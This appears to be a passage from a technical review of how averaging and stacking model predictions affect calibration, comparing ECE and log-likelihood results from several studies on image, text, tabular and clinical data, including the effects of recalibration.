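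In Tanna and colleagues' experiments, averaging made almost no difference to ECE. The six models had ECEs between 0.024 and 0.042, with a mean of 0.0280, and their weighted average had an ECE of 0.0277. Giving each model its own temperature before averaging resulted in 0.0273. The best single model, TabICLv2, had an ECE of 0.0236, lower than any of the six combinations tested.

The likely reason is that the models are very similar. Tanna and colleagues measured how often pairs of models fail on the same cases, using a statistic with a maximum of 1, and found an average of 0.96. If the models also give similar probabilities, averaging them hardly changes the confidence. However, the statistic covers only whether answers are right or wrong, and two models can make the same mistakes with different confidence.

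The "calibration trap" in the paper's subtitle refers to stacking rather than averaging. Stacking the six models' predictions with a logistic regression gave a better average rank than weighted averaging for accuracy (5.0 versus 6.2, where 1 is best among 12 methods) but a worse one for log-likelihood (8.1 versus 5.5). Tanna and colleagues argue that the regression makes the probabilities too extreme.

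Tanna and colleagues describe stacking as the worst-calibrated combination, but the ECE gives little support for this, since stacking's ECE of 0.0272 is slightly lower than that of weighted averaging. Stacking's mean log-likelihood penalty was 0.288, compared with 0.282 for weighted averaging and 0.289 for a more elaborate form of stacking that ranked well. The warning about stacking is therefore based mainly on the ranks. It still matters for clinical models, because stacking is the natural choice when the models use different information about the patient.

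Differences of a few thousandths in ECE are hard to interpret here. Some of the data sets are medical, but they are small, and the paper doesn't report calibration separately for them. One diabetes data set has 768 patients, with about 154 in the test set. With 15 bins and so few patients, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.1. Tanna and colleagues also used only one random split of each data set.

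### Whether the starting confidence explains the effect

The next table sorts the experiments by the confidence of the single models. It leaves out experiments where that confidence is unknown, such as those with tabular models.

| Single models | Averaging clearly lowered the ECE | Averaging clearly raised the ECE | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | CIFAR-100 as trained; AG News and NCI1 without weight decay | None | Atrial fibrillation (lower) |
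| Close to calibrated | None | CIFAR-100 and AG News with separate temperatures | CIFAR-10 with separate temperatures (higher); four recalibrated ensembles (higher); Covertype (no change) |
| Underconfident | None | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with mixup | Retinal images (higher) |

No clear result contradicts the theory. But the overconfident models in the table were far from calibrated, with ECEs of about 0.1 or more. None of the experiments used models that were only slightly overconfident but disagreed a lot, for which the rough rule predicts that averaging would make calibration worse. To predict how averaging will affect a clinical model's calibration, an analyst therefore needs to know how much it will change the model's confidence and accuracy, as well as whether the model is overconfident.

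### Gains from recalibrating the average

Recalibrating after averaging usually helped when the average was clearly miscalibrated. The table gives the ECE of the average before and after fitting a single temperature to it. The first four rows come from Rahaman and Thiery, and the last four from Wu and Gales.

| Data | Cases used to fit the temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal images, mixup | 500 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
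| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images, mixup | 50 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images, mixup | 300 | 0.178 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, all images, no mixup | Not stated | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-100 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 5,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

For the retinal images, recalibration brought the ECE back to the level of a single network and kept the higher accuracy. The DenseNet-121 average was already close to calibrated, so recalibration offered no gain. Wu and Gales chose their temperatures by minimising the ECE itself, so their improvements may look somewhat better than they would by another measure.

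They also tried a separate temperature for each network before averaging. For LeNet, this gave an ECE of 0.032, clearly worse than the 0.022 from using one temperature after averaging. For the other designs, the difference was within the variation between runs.

A temperature fitted on very few cases is unreliable. With 50 validation images, the recalibrated ECE in the second row had a standard deviation of 0.029 across validation sets. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's CIFAR-10 experiment, a shared temperature fitted on 50 images raised the ECE of the average from 0.009 to 0.012, while one fitted on 250 images lowered it to 0.006.

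On the atrial fibrillation recordings, temperature scaling did not lower the ensembles' calibration error, although it improved their log-likelihood penalty by 21% for AlexNet and 29% for ResNet. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, did lower the calibration error.

| Ensemble | Measure | Average | With temperature scaling | With isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ECE | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
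| AlexNet | ACE | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| ResNet | ECE | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| ResNet | ACE | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

Bench and colleagues found that recalibration overcorrected, leaving the predictions underconfident. They had fitted the correction on 15,081 recordings from 34 people outside the test set. It would be too strong for the 24 people in the test set if the networks made fewer confident mistakes on them than on those 34. More recordings from the same 34 people would not fix this, because the correction has to work for new patients.
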